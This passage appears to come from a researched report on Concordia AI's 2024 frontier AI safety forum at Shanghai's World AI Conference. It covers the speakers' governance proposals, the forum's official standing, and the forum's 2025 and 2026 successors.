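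Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, wanted governments to make commitments to each other. He presented the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which proposed that states agree on broad principles and then negotiate detailed protocols. One protocol could leave low-risk AI alone, require licenses for higher-risk systems, confine very high-risk work to a joint international laboratory, and ban extremely dangerous AI until sufficient safeguards existed. He warned that people were probably underestimating how fast AI would develop and how much it would change. If he is right, informal exchanges between experts could easily come too late.

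Later events have given both men some support. According to Concordia AI, the American and Chinese governments agreed in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The agreement came only four months after the forum, but it did not cover how companies build and test frontier models. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to set up an official AI dialogue, but Sheehan still considered binding agreements unlikely.

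The speakers also disagreed about the United Nations. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for a centralized UN office for AI, similar to the European Union's AI Office. He emphasized the difficulty of governing systems that change themselves and the need for safety red lines. A central body could in principle hold every country to the same red lines. But the EU's office is backed by binding law, and a UN office would need governments to grant it comparable powers.

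Robert Trager of Oxford University agreed that the UN mattered, especially for development and standard-setting, but he wanted several international institutions with different functions. He thought some areas of AI governance did not need international rules. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, added that cooperation should not be limited to states. He and Xue Lan of Tsinghua saw value in expert dialogues outside official channels.

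Irene Solaiman, then head of global policy at Hugging Face, defended openness. Her employer had a clear interest in the question, since it runs a platform where developers share AI models. She argued that transparency makes AI safer by letting researchers improve datasets and check each other's work. This is a strong case for publishing data and test results, but a weaker one for releasing the weights of the most capable models. Anyone who has the weights can try to train the safeguards away, and Song had just described how fragile those safeguards were. Concordia AI's summary records no direct reply to Solaiman. The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when Concordia AI published an analysis of whether China's open release of its best models was safe.

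### What the forum produced

Concordia AI collected video recordings of the forum in a YouTube playlist and published a written summary in its newsletter. The summary mentions no joint statement, pledge or report, whereas the Hong Kong session seven months earlier had released a draft report.

The list of speakers may partly explain this. Nobody from a Chinese AI company spoke, so no speaker could have promised to change how such a company trained or tested its models. Chinese developers made their promises elsewhere. Zhipu AI signed international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance announced commitments from 17 companies that December, according to Concordia AI, which did not connect either set to the forum.

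Two documents from the same week are easy to mistake for the forum's work. The Shanghai Declaration, which called for AI development that ensured "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", came from WAIC as a whole. It was issued a day before the forum, although the English text in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) gives the forum's date. Shanghai AI Lab and a group of policy advisers released the second document, a report on AI safety as a global public good, at WAIC.

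Some participants later wrote together. Tse and Ng joined Sheehan, Trager and others on *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the same idea. They might have collaborated even without the forum, since they already belonged to the same small circle of researchers.

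## What official standing and backing did the forum have?

The 2024 forum was on the official program of the state-backed World AI Conference (WAIC), and a Shanghai government official opened the forum. No available source names a government body as the forum's host, co-organizer or sponsor. Concordia AI hosted forums at WAIC again in 2025 and 2026.

### One forum among 107

Concordia AI counted 15 forums about AI safety or governance among the 107 at WAIC 2024, compared with 10 out of 133 in 2023. The share rose from 7.5% to 14%, partly because there were fewer forums overall in 2024. Fifteen forums would have been about 11% of the 2023 total.

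Concordia AI counted a session as a safety or governance forum if its title included a word such as "safety", "governance", "law", "trustworthy" or "ethics". This method could include a session on copyright law and miss one on loss of control whose title used none of the keywords. The count is therefore a fair guide to how much governance WAIC advertised, but not to how many sessions dealt with frontier risks.

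*Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024), a local news report published by Shine during the conference, gives a lower figure of ten "relevant forums" on AI ethics and governance, with subjects including legislation, intellectual property, value alignment and "AI for Good". Shine doesn't explain how it counted. It may have reported a narrower group of sessions, perhaps one that the organizers had put under a single heading, while Concordia AI's keywords picked up every suitable title. Concordia AI's figure for 2023 was also ten, so comparing it with Shine's figure for 2024 would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

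WAIC gave AI safety and governance more space on its program than two other conferences with central government support. Concordia AI found two forums on safety or governance at the 2024 World Internet Conference and none at that year's Zhongguancun Forum, a science and technology conference in Beijing. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Schedule for WAIC 2024* (2024) listed "AI ethics and governance" first among its key topics.

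Concordia AI's session was still a fairly minor part of the conference. The organization called it a "specialized" forum, and it ranked below the three main forums. Governments discussed safety elsewhere, at a ministerial roundtable of more than 30 countries.

### Tsinghua's forum on 4 July

The day before Concordia AI's session, WAIC included another forum on the governance of frontier AI, titled "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies: Governance Challenges and Response Measures". Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) organized it at the Shanghai World Expo Center, according to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). Neither I-AIIG's account nor Shine's mentions Concordia AI.

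The two events covered the same subject and had several participants in common. Xue Lan, the institute's dean, chaired the keynote session on 4 July and spoke at Concordia AI's forum the next day. Zhang Linghan, Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matt Sheehan also took part in both.

Tsinghua's forum had different keynote speakers, however. Andrew Yao spoke about existential threats and "provably safe AGI" but also about models memorizing private data. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, sent a video speech. Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology talked about data security through an AI-generated avatar of himself. Unlike Concordia AI's forum, Tsinghua's also had speakers from Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Alibaba.

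Shine reports that Tsinghua's forum also launched a white paper on uses of AI in Chinese healthcare, manufacturing, transport and finance, along with an "AI for Good" partnership program. Neither was part of Concordia AI's series.

### Evidence of official backing in 2024

The clearest sign of official approval is the opening speech by Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai Municipal Government. According to Concordia AI, he referred to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and the city's policy for promoting the AI industry, and said Shanghai wanted a leading role in AI safety and governance. He said the city would explore testing for large models and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision, and would support safety researchers.

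Shanghai set up an AI safety and governance laboratory that same month, which gave Zhuang's promises some support, but Concordia AI had seen no news of the lab's work by early 2025.

His presence shows that the city government knew about the forum and was willing to be associated with it, but a speech is not sponsorship, and the summary of his remarks mentions no money or formal endorsement. More senior figures appeared elsewhere at the conference, including the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who announced the Shanghai Declaration at the opening ceremony.

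Shanghai AI Lab was the most involved institution after Concordia AI. Its director, Zhou Bowen, gave the closing remarks, and it supplied four of the 26 speakers, more than any other institution. Concordia AI doesn't call the laboratory a co-host in its account of the forum, although the laboratory's role looks like that of a partner, especially after the joint draft report in Hong Kong. Three other speakers (Zhang Linghan, Zeng Yi and Ruimin He) sat on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Their attendance added to the forum's prestige but did not make it a UN event.

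A formal list of backers would settle the question, and some WAIC forums publish one. I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), a notice for a session two years later, sorts them by role:

- The guiding organization was the office of WAIC's organizing committee.
- The organizers were I-AIIG, the International AI Governance Association and a United Nations University hub.
- Huawei was the co-organizer.
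- The six supporting organizations included UNICEF's China office and the state-owned company China Telecom.

No similar list has been found for Concordia AI's 2024 forum, although the full Chinese program could contain one. Concordia AI says it "hosted" the forum, which leaves unclear whether a Chinese listing would have called it the host, the organizer or both. It also doesn't say in its account who paid for the event.

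### Brian Tse's advisory role

Tse's position as an "AI Governance Advisor" to WAIC is a closer tie to the conference than a speech by a visiting official. However, the evidence for it is Concordia AI's announcement of a Singapore event, which dates from at least a year after the 2024 forum. Concordia AI's account of that forum describes him only as Concordia AI's chief executive.

There is no evidence that the role came before the forum, so it can't be used to explain how Concordia AI got its place. Tse could still have held it earlier, because a short event summary might not list all of a moderator's positions. It is also unclear from the announcement who appointed him, what he advises on, or whether he has any say over the program.

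### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Concordia AI hosted a forum at each of the next two conferences, under a different name each time.

| Year | All WAIC forums | Safety and governance forums, by Concordia AI's count | Concordia AI's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 133 | 10 | none known |
| 2024 | 107 | 15 | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum |
| 2025 | more than 100 | 16 | AI Safety and Governance Forum |
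| 2026 | 158 | no figure available | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum |

The total for 2026 comes from Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

In 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association ran WAIC's first plenary on safety, while Concordia AI's forum did not gain a more prominent place on the program. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened the plenary. Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

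The plenary also released an updated set of safety commitments for Chinese companies, with five new signatories. A senior city leader opened the event, and a central government official endorsed its organizer. Together, these were much stronger official backing than anything on record for Concordia AI's 2024 forum.

Concordia AI also strengthened its position by co-writing a framework with Shanghai AI Lab for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, which the lab released at the same conference. The framework sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. An accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 large models against them. Concordia AI also helped run a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford research groups and two Tsinghua institutes.

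Concordia AI hosted a forum again in 2026, the year President Xi gave the conference's keynote. It invited newsletter readers to the "Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum" on 17 July, the first day of the four-day conference, and published takeaways on 11 August. "Agentic" refers to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Concordia AI's post list names Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, who had all spoken in 2024, along with two newcomers, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who has served as the UN secretary-general's technology envoy. The subjects included open weights and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

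On 19 July, Concordia AI also used the conference to launch the second version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. The government-supported association organized a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure on 18 July, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Concordia AI had therefore kept its forum but had not become the conference's main organizer on safety.

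### What a place on a state program is worth

Most outside accounts treat WAIC as a tool of Chinese policy. The Jamestown Foundation describes it as an instrument for spreading China's vision of AI at home and abroad. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter by an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls it a "shopfront" for Chinese products and governance proposals. Shanghai's AI plan for 2019–2021 listed the conference as one of the platforms the city would use to attract "global innovation resources".

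The 2026 conference gave this view further support. There, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai with 29 founding members. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of them was a major Western democracy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) also says China aims to build alternative institutions for governing AI. A forum with Bengio and a UN envoy among its speakers makes such a conference look more open and serious, whatever the speakers say.

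Tse does not seem to disagree about China's aims. "China is positioning itself as an architect of multilateral AI governance," he said in Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*. The same event can benefit both Chinese diplomacy and safety researchers, so the more important question is whether the researchers gain anything besides a place to speak.

Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the four contributors to *Reporting Back*, reported that people close to China's regulators had told him "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chinese AI companies mostly treated safety as a matter of following the rules, and losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities. He expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thought cooperation against criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber, biological or chemical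 attacks had a better chance.

Experts can agree at a forum every year without changing what developers do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that, by the time of the 2025 conference, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them.

Paul Triolo, another contributor, attended the same conference and was more hopeful. He called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and thought that foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. He saw a network of laboratories, universities, standards bodies and AI developers that appeared together at workshops and closed meetings, rather than the single Chinese AI safety institute that foreign observers had spent two years looking for. He thought these organizations could become useful partners for foreign testers.

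Xi's speech gives Triolo's view some support. Xi said that AI had to be "safe, secure and controllable", a familiar official phrase, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But in DigiChina's collection of comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that this was Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. She was not sure that he meant what foreign alignment researchers mean by it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group also saw a real change of tone but wondered whether action would follow.

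Speakers at Concordia AI's forum had warned about the same danger two years earlier, but that is not evidence that they influenced Xi. Other people had more direct access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 and warned at that year's WAIC that self-improving AI could escape human control.

There is better evidence that WAIC gives foreign experts access to officials. Around the 2025 conference, Geoffrey Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and, separately named in the reports, Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Concordia AI reports that AI safety was on the agenda, though the official summaries don't specify which risks they discussed. As far as anyone has reported, these meetings were not arranged through Concordia AI's forum, but they show that foreign experts can meet senior officials when both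 are in the city for the week.

Access to Chinese experts may matter almost as much. At Tsinghua's 2024 forum, Sheehan said that scholars played a larger part in AI governance in China than in the United States. If so, a foreign researcher who persuades a Chinese professor at a specialized forum may reach policymakers indirectly. The smaller sessions also suit detailed argument better than the main stage. Samm Sacks of New America wrote for DigiChina that officials and academics spoke carefully in the leadership speeches in 2026, while participants in the sub-forums she attended discussed practical questions, such as whether AI agents should be legally liable for their actions.

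The top of the conference program now offers fewer contacts with Americans. The Jamestown Foundation notes that none of the prominent American guests of earlier years, such as Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt, attended in 2026. Concordia AI's forum still had Nelson as a speaker, which makes it more valuable as a meeting place.

Even close ties to Shanghai AI Lab offer limited access to power. Triolo considers the lab perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator of frontier models, but he sees little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve them.

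As a small organization that needs the organizers' goodwill every summer, Concordia AI has a reason to avoid offending them. It has still published some mild criticism of the conference in an English-language newsletter. It wrote that the action plan released at WAIC 2025 lacked clear mechanisms for carrying it out, and that the significance of that year's ministerial meeting was unclear.
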